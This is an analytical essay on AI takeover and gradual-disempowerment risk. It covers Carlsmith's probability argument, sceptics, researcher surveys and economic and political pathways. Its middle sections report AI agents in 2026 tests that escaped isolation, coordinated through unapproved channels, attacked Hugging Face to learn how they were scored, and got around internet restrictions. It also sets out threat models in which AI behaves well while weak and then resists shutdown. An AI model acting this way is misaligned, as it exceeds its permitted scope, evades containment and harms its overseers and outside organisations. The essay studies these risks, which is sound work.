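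Heninger and Johnson suspect that human brains are partly chaotic too. If so, nobody could work out what to say to a minister today to make her sign a particular order next spring. This is mildly reassuring, but readers of the post replied that people cope with the weather mainly by preparing for whatever comes. A good pinball player can't predict the ball's path for the next minute either, but keeps it within reach of the flippers. A machine that spoke to the minister every day could similarly correct its mistakes. The persuasion experiments in which most of the effect faded within months tested a single chat, so they provide little evidence about the effect of daily conversations.

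### What thinking can't speed up

A superintelligence would also have to wait for physical processes and experiments. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of Wired magazine, calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism". Kelly (2017) points out in *The AI Cargo Cult* that cells grow at their own pace, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulations help, but they run faster than reality only because they leave something out, so someone still has to test them against reality.

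Suppose a new vaccine takes ten years, three for thinking and seven for growing cells, running trials and building a factory. A machine that did all the thinking instantly would still need seven years. It might cut that to four by designing better experiments, but it could not make the physical work nearly instant.

AI systems also run on chips, which need electricity, cooling and repairs, and only a few factories in the world can make the most advanced chips. People currently run the factories and do the upkeep, so an AI that got rid of people too early would soon stop working.

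Kelly's deeper objection is that there is no single scale of intelligence for machines to move up. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it hid thousands of acorns, which no person could do, and a calculator does arithmetic better than anyone. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless and that the expectation of a superhuman AI takeover is closer to religious belief than to science.

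Intelligence does have many parts. But Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, replies that people often compare things with many parts, and that a mansion can be better to live in than a shack even though houses differ in many ways. A takeover would also depend on only some abilities, such as planning, persuasion and breaking into computers, so an AI that was worse than humans at other tasks could still succeed.

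Some of Kelly's evidence has become less convincing. He wrote that AI was not getting twice as smart every three years, or even every ten. His claim is hard to test because there is no agreed measure of smartness, but METR's time horizon for AI on software tasks grew more than a hundredfold in the three years to February 2026.

### An advantage is enough

All these limits apply to people too. Generals can't forecast the weather two months ahead, and they have to wait for factories to supply them, but some still win wars. To win, a side only has to be better than its opponent at the things that decide the contest, and it doesn't have to be near the limits of physics.

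In November 1532 Francisco Pizarro and about 168 men captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa while an army of tens of thousands camped nearby. The Spaniards could barely talk to anyone without an interpreter. They had horses, steel and a plan their opponents didn't expect, which was to capture the ruler as Hernán Cortés had done in Mexico. They were also helped greatly by a recent Inca civil war, epidemics that had probably killed many Incas, and peoples who resented Inca rule and joined the invaders. Even so, the last Inca stronghold didn't fall until 1572.

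The comparison suggests that a small group can bring down a large society if it arrives with the right advantages at the right time. Pizarro relied on divisions among the people he conquered, and an AI could likewise find human allies who hoped to gain from its success. But an AI would depend on power stations and chip factories that its opponents could shut down, whereas Pizarro's men could eat local food.

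### The takeover argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the modern argument for an AI takeover in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Carlsmith later stated it more carefully. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute defend the most pessimistic version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

Carlsmith's argument starts with systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems make plans and carry them out, and their picture of the world is good enough to include what they would gain from having power over people. Companies have strong reasons to build such systems, because a program that can run a project is worth more than one that only answers questions about it.

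Next, these systems pursue goals that differ from what people intended. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar contains energy. People then invented sweeteners that taste like sugar but provide almost no energy. Similarly, training that rewards good results could produce a system that pursues something that only coincided with good results during training. One weakness of the comparison is that engineers, unlike evolution, can examine what they have made and retrain it. But they might not notice the problem in time, because they still can't interpret much of a model's activity.

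The third step, which Bostrom calls instrumental convergence, is that power helps with most goals. An AI whose only goal was to make trains run on time would do better with more money and computers, and worse if somebody switched it off. So it could have a reason to gather resources and resist interference without anything like greed or fear.

The system then needs an opportunity. Bostrom argued that a system with bad goals might behave well while it was weak, because people would otherwise correct it. It would act on those goals only once people could no longer stop it. On this view, years of good behaviour would be poor evidence of safety. People may also give it the opportunity. David Krueger, who runs a non-profit that works on AI risk, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that people hand more and more power to AI as it automates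 the economy.

Finally, nobody can reverse the result. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't work against the people cleaning it up, as a capable system with conflicting goals might. Bostrom thought humanity could quickly become extinct because people consist of useful resources, including "conveniently located atoms" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). According to Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?*, Soares expects AI systems to become self-sufficient and perhaps to make the planet uninhabitable. He puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 50% and has stopped paying into his pension.

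Extinction requires much more than a takeover does. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a catastrophe could kill billions and still leave survivors, because people live all over the world and some depend very little on modern infrastructure. But survivors who had no way to regain control would be disempowered, so the takeover argument doesn't depend on extinction.

Each step is plausible, but each could fail. A common objection to the argument is that people already create powerful new agents, such as children and companies, without losing the planet to them. Carlsmith answers that these agents have human abilities and mostly human values. He is also cautious about an analogy that supports his own side, in which humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of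 mice.

### Carlsmith's six probabilities

Carlsmith broke the argument into six claims, estimated how likely each would be if all the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities. He used 2070 as the deadline because many of his readers could expect to be alive then.

| Claim | Probability, given the claims above | All claims so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build capable AI systems that plan and understand power | 65% | 65% |
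| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do enormous damage, such as $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

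He called the total of about 5% "highly-unstable", and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Changing the two 40% estimates in the table to 60% and keeping the others the same more than doubles the total, to almost 12%. Nobody has data that could tell 40% from 60% for either claim, so the total is a summary of one careful person's judgment rather than a measurement.

Some critics think that multiplying the probabilities of several steps pushes the final estimate too low. A person who hesitates to give any step more than 70% will get less than 12% for any six-step argument, however strong it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. The forecaster Eli Lifland adds in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that the report treats the task as avoiding a catastrophe, when people need to reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. Reaching that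 state also takes several steps, and people could fail at any of them. Soares, who also reviewed the report, used three steps instead of six and gave them probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%.

In a discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith accepts that the worry is real but says that refusing to break a claim into parts can hide how many things must go wrong together. He added an appendix that makes the argument with fewer premises. His estimate and Soares's differ by a factor of fifteen, mainly because they disagree about how hard alignment is and whether people would recover from early failures, which better arithmetic can't settle.

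### If AI gains power, do people lose it?

Carlsmith's fifth claim moves from AI systems gaining power to humanity losing it. Bales asks whether the loss follows from the gain. The inference that people must become weaker if AI systems become powerful mixes up two meanings of power. When someone has illegitimate power *over* others, those people have lost something. But someone can gain the power *to* do things without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures cancer gets rich and can do much more than before, and the patients can do much more too.

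The third step of the takeover argument is about the power to do things, since money and computers help with most goals. So it doesn't directly follow that people would lose anything. Bales thinks the argument can still work in two ways. An AI might take control of people to use their labour or to stop them interfering. Or it might leave them alone but, without any hostility, use up land, energy and materials they need.

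Either way, much depends on how broad the system's goals are. A system that has to advise, within the next minute, whether to buy a particular share would gain little from controlling a government. One that has to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, could always use more resources and might treat even slight human interference as a threat. Bales considers it an open question whether AI systems will have such broad goals. He leaves aside the possibility that many systems with narrow goals might together do similar damage.

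Controlling people would also make sense only for a system of middling ability. A weak one couldn't do it, and a very strong one would have little to gain from human workers and little to fear from human anger. Bales calls the range in between the "Goldilocks zone". AI might pass through this zone as it improves. But the zone might not exist, if any system strong enough to control humanity were also too strong to need to. A system with no reason to control people could still take their resources.

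A system in the zone might still prefer trade to force. Countries often buy from neighbours they could invade, because wars are expensive and the stronger side sometimes loses. People would have their own AI systems to fight with, and if several advanced systems were competing, people could ally with some against the others. But Bales warns that an AI could gain power over people through trade, much as critics say rich lenders do with poor countries. He also describes an odd case in which AI systems run the rest of the galaxy and leave the Earth to humanity, where people might live well but have no say in what happens anywhere else.

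Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's assumptions hold, but that the evidence for those assumptions is speculative. He guesses that AI won't seek power without limit. He published this in 2024, before AI agents began breaking into other organisations' computers.

### The agents that broke into real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents when some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's investigation, published that August, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel. About 700 of them took part in the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test would be scored.

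OpenAI's researchers didn't know the attack was happening, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. It lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, and OpenAI says it worked out only on the 20th that its agents were probably responsible. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly, in incidents going back to April. It disclosed a fourth case in September.

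The agents went beyond their scope, the systems and actions that their task permitted. Containment, the barriers meant to keep them inside the test, also failed. A company may be able to repair a barrier in a week, but it is harder to train an agent that stays within its task when the barrier has a hole. A safety plan that assumes each copy works alone is also of little use if hundreds of copies can share what they find.

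The incidents also bear on the claim that power helps with most goals. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified goals, but no public example of a system with misaligned goals seeking power. Access to another company's computers is a small amount of power in Carlsmith's sense. The agents took it because it was useful for a test score, and they needed no ambition to rule anyone to do so.

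This is still very far from a takeover. OpenAI had asked the agents to break into something as part of a hacking test, and they broke into the wrong target. According to METR, they were seeking information about a scoring program, which is the kind of short-term goal Bales considers less dangerous. Carlsmith's fourth claim requires damage on the scale of $1 trillion, and his fifth requires that nobody can undo it. Hugging Face noticed the attack within days, and OpenAI then moved to contain its agents. The incidents are good evidence that agents can get past current controls, but they don't show what an agent would do if it controlled something important, or whether it would try to keep that control.

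### The sceptics

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that debates about superintelligence pay too much attention to what AI can do and too little to how much power people give it. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly and are careful in dangerous areas. A system that took instructions too literally, or ignored common sense, would fail at minor jobs long before anyone put it in charge of a power grid. People competing with AI also have computers to help them, including AI.

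This is a strong objection to stories in which a single program wakes up and outwits a defenceless world. It is weaker against a system that behaves well in minor jobs because doing so is useful to it at that stage, and weaker still when nobody gave the system the power it used. OpenAI's agents, for example, had no permission to enter Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that this was a security failure, and that engineers have long restricted what programs can reach. That experience should help if companies take the time to apply it.

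They also doubt that AI could greatly outdo trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests, because chance and human stubbornness limit AI and people alike. The argument from chaos supports their view on forecasting. More recent evidence counts against their view on persuasion, since an AI beat professional canvassers at raising donations. But persuading someone to give a few pence to charity does not show that an AI could persuade a general to attempt a coup.

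Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is much more dismissive. Bales quotes him calling the idea of an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous". LeCun has long argued that the urge to dominate comes from the evolution of social animals and has little to do with intelligence, so a machine wouldn't have it unless somebody built it in. This answers people who imagine AI as a jealous god, but not Bostrom, whose argument requires only that control be useful to the system. The agents at Hugging Face didn't need an urge to dominate either.

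In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), LeCun says that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because people will get nearly all their information through AI. The few humans who owned it would then be in charge. Some sceptics go further and say that talk of doomsday leads to regulation that protects the largest companies from smaller rivals. That could be true even if the risk of an AI takeover is real.

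### Asking the researchers

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both take the threat seriously. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* reports that Hinton estimates a 50% chance of human extinction from losing control of superintelligence. Since the three disagree this much, it makes sense to ask more researchers.

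AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It asks how likely they think it is that progress in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", in the wording given by *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The group collected its latest answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses, about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

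The median answer was 10%, but some very high answers raised the mean to 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined the answers to three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the previous round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. The 1,321 who answered this question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that their answers ranged from 0% to 100%. That paper also put the question to 241 language models. The models' agreement with the latest human median is little additional evidence, because they learned from human writing that includes these surveys.

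Campaigners often misquote the result. Aaron Scher, who works at the same institute as Soares, told TVW that the median researcher sees about a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". But the survey question also covers disempowerment that leaves everyone alive, so the answers can't show how many researchers expect people to die.

Others object to the survey itself. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, declined to take part in the 2023 round. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of the questions were asked from the point of view of people who already expect doom. The survey's leader replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have made its methods look less robust than they are. A 10% response rate is a problem in any case, because worried people may be more willing to complete a long survey about the future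 of AI.

The bias could also run the other way. AI Impacts thinks the survey includes too few people from the leading companies, which publish less than they used to, and some of those people are very worried. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said publicly in September that he puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. That same week, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). By then, the survey answers were more than 18 months old, and they predated all of the 2026 break-ins.

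Answers vary greatly depending on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* put a similar question to people attending a talk at Harvard, and their mean answer before the talk was 50.5%. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises a poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts. In that poll, three mathematics professors at one Swedish university put the risk by 2050 at 60–80%, others thought it was low, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to give a number.

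The definition of catastrophe matters just as much. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. But $100 billion in losses was enough to count as a catastrophe, and a single severe hurricane can cost that much.

People can also think a disaster is fairly likely but worry more about other things. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

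So the surveys are good evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously, but poor evidence of how large it is, since nobody can check these forecasts against past takeovers. They are even less useful for judging how likely a *sudden* takeover is, because the question doesn't specify how humanity would lose power. A researcher who fears an AI coup and one who expects people to gradually hand over their jobs and offices could both answer 10%.

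## Gradual disempowerment through the economy, the state and culture

Humanity could lose control of its future even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. Firms, governments and individuals might each replace people with AI because it was cheaper or better, one job or decision at a time, until people had little influence left. *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Jan Kulveit and colleagues published in January 2025, explains in detail how this could happen.

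Kulveit and colleagues begin by explaining why institutions serve people. People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, go on strike or boycott a company. But institutions also serve people because they can't function without them. A firm needs workers and customers, an army needs soldiers, and a religion needs believers, so none of them can last long if they neglect people completely. Nobody designed this second protection, and it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. If AI could do the work, the fighting and the preaching, institutions could neglect people and still survive.

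Institutions that depend on people don't always treat them well. Plantation owners relied entirely on the labour of enslaved people and treated them atrociously. Being needed gives people power only if they can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues accept that institutions have done terrible things while they still needed people. They claim only that this need limited the harm, and that AI could remove the limit.

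### The economy

People supply labour and spend their wages on things they want. In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60% of the economy for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. A café owner sells coffee to earn a living, and most of the customers can afford it because somebody needs their work.

Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do others. A calculator does the arithmetic, but a person still has to decide which sums are worth doing. AI might eventually do both. Wages would then shrink, and so would the share of spending that ordinary people control. Suppose a landowner can sell a field to a housebuilder or to a company that builds data centres. The housebuilder can often pay more when households do 70% of all spending, but if their share falls to 10%, the field will probably go to the data centre company, even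 though nobody involved wants people to be homeless.

Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why firms would replace people:

- A firm that has a person approve every decision will be slower than one that doesn't.
- Copying a trained AI takes only computing power, while training an accountant takes years.
- Employers have to pay social security contributions for people and follow rules on their wages and safety.
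- If students expect AI to take over accountancy, fewer will study it, which leaves firms short of accountants and gives them another reason to use AI.

People might still get richer while directing a shrinking share of the economy, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI businesses would outbid people for land, energy and materials until many couldn't afford necessities. This could happen even after a period of rising wages. In a simple model the paper adapts from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages grow at first and then collapse before AI has taken over every task.

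People could live on shares in AI companies instead of wages, but wealth doesn't always preserve power. The paper cites England's landed aristocracy, which entered the Industrial Revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The state could also tax AI companies and give everyone an income, but people would then be safe only as long as the state wanted to keep paying them.

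### The state

States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need helped push rulers to give their subjects more of a say. AI could reduce the need. For example, a state might get half its revenue from taxes on people's work. If AI then took over much of the economy, the state might raise the same total with only a tenth coming from people's work and most of the rest from AI companies.

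| | Half from people's work | A tenth from people's work |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on people's work | 50 | 10 |
| Other revenue | 50 | 90 |
| Revenue lost if 40% of workers stop work for a year | 20 | 4 |
| Extra revenue if better schools raise earnings by 20% | 10 | 2 |
| Cost of the better schools | 5 | 5 |

Suppose the state gives in to strikers whenever a strike would cost it more than meeting their demands. At first, strikers can win reforms that cost up to 20 units. Later they can win only those that cost up to 4, a four-fifths drop in their bargaining power. The schools also go from a profit of 5 units to a loss of 3, so a state that cared only about revenue would stop funding them.

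The example keeps total revenue fixed, which may be too pessimistic. If AI made the state ten times richer, the tenth of its revenue that comes from taxing people's earnings would be 100 units, and a 20% rise in earnings would add 20. The schools would then be worth paying for again, even if they cost somewhat more. A strike would cost the state 40 units, but that is still only 4% of its revenue, so it could afford to wait until the strikers ran out of money. The example also leaves out votes, which don't depend on how much tax people pay.

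The nearest real cases are rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues use them as evidence that a state becomes less responsive to its citizens when it doesn't need their taxes. Political scientists disagree. In 2001 Michael Ross compared many countries and found that those with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that greater reliance on oil generally didn't make them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But every oil state still needs people to run its offices and its army, so a state run largely by AI could be less responsive than any of them.

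Soldiers and police matter because they can refuse to use force. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. Thousands of police and soldiers stood ready, but they let the march go ahead, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. A government with automated weapons would need fewer people willing to shoot, and automated surveillance might let it arrest the organisers before a march began.

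Ordinary officials use their judgment in smaller ways, such as overlooking a late form when the applicant has been in hospital. An AI could do this too, perhaps more fairly. But if AI also wrote and interpreted the law, the law could become so complicated that people couldn't use it without AI.

### Culture

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, culture means beliefs, values and habits as well as art and media. Ideas have always needed people to create them and pass them on, which limits how much damage an idea can do. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand American members in the 19th century and have only a few today. Harmful ideas can still last for centuries, but one that destroys all its followers usually disappears with them.

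AI could weaken this limit, because programs could keep writing, translating and arguing for an idea that had no human followers. They could also test thousands of versions of a message and keep the ones people find hardest to resist. Societies learn to deal with new dangers slowly, as many people learned to ignore spam email, and they might not have time if the dangers changed every week.

The paper illustrates how an idea can spread through machines with Sydney, an emotional and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and some of this text became training data for other models. A few lines of prompting could later produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm was small and people did much of the spreading, so Sydney is only weak evidence for a culture that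 no longer depends on people.

Human culture might also flourish and still lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who use modern tools to make elaborate traditional art and communicate more easily, but have little influence over the larger societies around them.

The argument that AI could disempower people through culture is more speculative than the arguments about taxes or wages, because it is hard to say what people would have believed without AI, and tastes have always changed. Cultural change is more worrying when individuals defer to AI, because someone who asks a chatbot what to think about an election may pass the answer on to friends as their own opinion.

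### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state, the economy and culture can spread harm to one another as well as keep one another in check. If companies stop paying people, voters might demand an income from the state, and the state might regulate chatbots that spread lies. But tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape both laws and attitudes to smoking.

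Repairing one institution can also put more strain on another. Suppose AI replaces most workers, and the state taxes AI companies to give everyone an income. This replaces their lost wages, but people now depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. They might demand more power for voters, but that helps only if voters can still form their own opinions. If AI companies are shaping those opinions, the state could restrict what chatbots tell people. It would then have great power over culture as well as everyone's income.

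No one has to plan this. A manager who replaces a team with AI wants to save money, and a minister who buys automated weapons wants to keep up with a neighbouring country. If they refuse, the firm may lose customers to a competitor or the country may become weaker than its neighbour. The paper concludes that aligning each AI system with its owner's instructions would not be enough to prevent this, because every system could do its job well while people as a whole lost influence.

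### Approving decisions without governing

Officials could keep their posts and legal powers but lose control of government. Suppose a city council uses an AI to draft its budget. The AI cuts bus services by 8% and spends more on drains, for reasons the councillors can't follow. They can approve or reject the budget, but if they want to restore the buses, they don't know what else would have to change. So they ask the AI for a new draft and accept what it tells them they would have to give up. The councillors don't govern the city, because they can't work out the alternatives or judge what each would sacrifice.

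The council could reject everything it can't understand. This would preserve its control, but it would also give up anything the AI does better than people. Voters may object if they see lower taxes and working drains in a nearby city that relies more on AI.

Faulty automated systems can last for years even when their method is simple. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared people's benefit claims with their yearly tax records and assumed they had earned the same amount every fortnight. If a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and claimed benefits in the second, the scheme treated her as if she had earned A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, including those in which she had truthfully reported no income. It wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people. The scheme continued even though critics could explain its mistake in a sentence. If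 a large neural network had made the decisions, perhaps nobody could have explained the mistake so simply.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his cabinet and oversee public procurement. He promised that public tenders would be "100 percent free from corruption" (Tirana Times, *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis*, 2025). A week later, the government played a speech by Diella's avatar in parliament. The speech included the argument that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" (Semini, *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*, 2025).

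Diella's actual work has been much more modest. Diella began in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the state's website for public services, where it answered questions and guided people through online procedures, according to Nicole Anliker, a journalist at a Swiss newspaper. The president's decree that September made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so a human was still legally responsible. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* notes that procurement won't be left to Diella alone.

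There is little sign that Diella awards contracts. The IT expert Besmir Semanaj told DW that there was no public evidence it had become an autonomous decision-maker. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported in August that Diella would "eventually" help to evaluate tenders. An undated government notice, Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, sets a target of autumn the following year for bringing AI into procurement. Diella has presented a new model of centralised purchasing, but did so in a video message, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*.

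However, Charter 97 reports that experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations credited Diella with making procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. This is hard to reconcile with later reports that Diella has yet to take on its role in tenders, unless the experts were including help with paperwork.

So far, Diella has given power mainly to the people who control the software. The state agency AKSHI developed it with Microsoft and reports directly to Rama. Prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, according to IntelliNews. Alfapress' *New York Times*, which summarizes an American report, raises the worry that someone could program an AI minister to ignore certain evidence of corruption.

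Rama has since announced a second procurement system, Gjoni. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him as saying that the process will be "manually auditable", so that losing bidders can check every page. This would be a safeguard if the pages gave reasons and someone could overturn a bad decision. If the pages gave only scores, bidders could check that the scores were added correctly but not why each one was given.

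A less famous part of the project may affect democracy more. McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member* reports that the government expects 83 AI assistants for members of parliament to be ready by the end of 2026. They are meant to summarise sessions members miss and suggest responses during debates. Rama's Socialist Party won 83 of the 140 seats in 2025, and he has said the assistants are for its members. If those members come to rely on the suggestions, they will still vote but will think less for themselves, and whoever sets up the assistants will gain influence over the majority.

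### Misleading measurements and accumulating damage

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a similar loss of control in *What failure looks like* (2019). He starts from the gap between what people want and what they can easily measure. An automated police force, for example, could reduce reported crime by preventing crime or by making it harder to report. Training by trial and error strengthens whatever lowers the number. People would notice some of these failures and choose better measures. But as the world became more complicated, they would need AI to find those measures too, and they would have to judge that AI by something easy to measure.

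In the second part of the post, some AI systems also seek influence for its own sake. They behave well at first, because useful systems get more influence. Then a war, cyberattack or natural disaster causes many automated systems to fail at once, and people can't recover. People could also lose control without an obvious catastrophe, for example if generals give an order and the machines ignore it. A gradual loss of control could therefore make a sudden takeover easier.

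In the comments, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that the in-between stage is unstable. He argued that if AI were fairly well aligned, people would use it to repair the damage, and if they had already lost the ability to repair it, they would soon lose nearly everything. Christiano accepted that the stage might last only about a year, but thought it mattered because it would be people's last chance to act. He also thought people would probably solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

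*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks, in which a single event such as a takeover causes the disaster, from accumulative ones, in which smaller harms weaken society over time until some event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh imagines an accumulative disaster in 2040. AI has already eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, false videos have made people distrust the news, and governments watch their citizens closely. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, distrust hampers the response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

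Kasirzadeh acknowledges that societies have recovered from many collapses, but argues that the world is now much more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is a mixed example, because most of those economies were growing again within two years. Her scenario shows how harms could make one another worse, but not how much damage a society can take before recovery becomes impossible.

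Kasirzadeh's disaster would be obvious to everyone, whereas people in Kulveit and colleagues' version might live through an economic boom and never agree that anything had gone wrong. Persuading people to change course would be harder during a boom than after blackouts and crashes, which would at least give them a reason to do so.

### Would people let it happen?

The philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks these scenarios portray people as too passive. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), he argues that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh include only feedback that makes the risk worse, and leave out feedback that would slow AI down or reverse its spread, such as protests, strikes and new laws. He thinks these responses make a smooth slide into disempowerment unlikely.

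Jedlička gives precedents for resistance to new technology. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI and won limits on its use. Resistance may be stronger this time, because many of the people who could lose their jobs are highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. The European Union, China and the United States are also unlikely to adopt AI in the same way or at the same speed.

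Jedlička adds that people may act before AI becomes very powerful, because they expect it to. He calls this a "social singularity", a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of superintelligence. It could stop superintelligence from arriving. It could also fail, and he concedes that a government might suppress a revolt and become stronger as a result.

His charge of omission is too strong, because these accounts mostly do include resistance, though they describe it as failing. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes riots, temporary recoveries, and citizens whose resistance to surveillance leads governments to watch them more closely. *What failure looks like* includes popular demands for reform and countries that try to stop. Kulveit and colleagues propose taxes on AI and rules that require human oversight.

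History doesn't settle who is right, because the people who resisted successfully were usually still needed. The machine-breakers lost after the British government sent thousands of soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Later factory workers won shorter hours and better pay partly by striking, which worked because the machines couldn't run without them. The Hollywood studios also still needed writers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI would remove the leverage that made many of these victories possible. The precedents are therefore most encouraging for the next few years, while employers and governments still need people for most things.

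### Signs of replacement and resistance in 2026

AI is taking over work fastest at the companies that build it. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these figures. But if the figures are roughly right, a company can hand over a large share of skilled work to AI within months.

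Other firms have moved more slowly. In August, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported Census figures showing that 22% of American firms used AI, up from 18% eight months earlier. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reported the same month that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms that saw any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Competition gives firms little reason to replace people with AI if doing so doesn't save money.

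Young workers may be an early exception. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in August that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement, and economists disagree about how much of the gap AI caused, because technology firms also cut hiring after interest rates rose. But people learn a profession in entry-level jobs, so if firms hire fewer beginners now, they will have fewer experienced people in ten years and more reason to rely on AI.

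There has also been resistance, some of it inside the companies. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. In September it announced a much wider pause on its most capable models after an agent got around internet restrictions, the Associated Press and Press Trust of India reported. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behavior in safety tests, according to Reuters. These decisions delayed OpenAI, though many people had assumed that no company in the race would slow down.

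However, the pauses followed break-ins and failed tests, which are easy to recognise as problems. Gradual disempowerment may never produce such an incident, because it could happen through ordinary decisions, such as a firm choosing not to replace a retiring accountant or a minister routinely accepting a machine's drafts.

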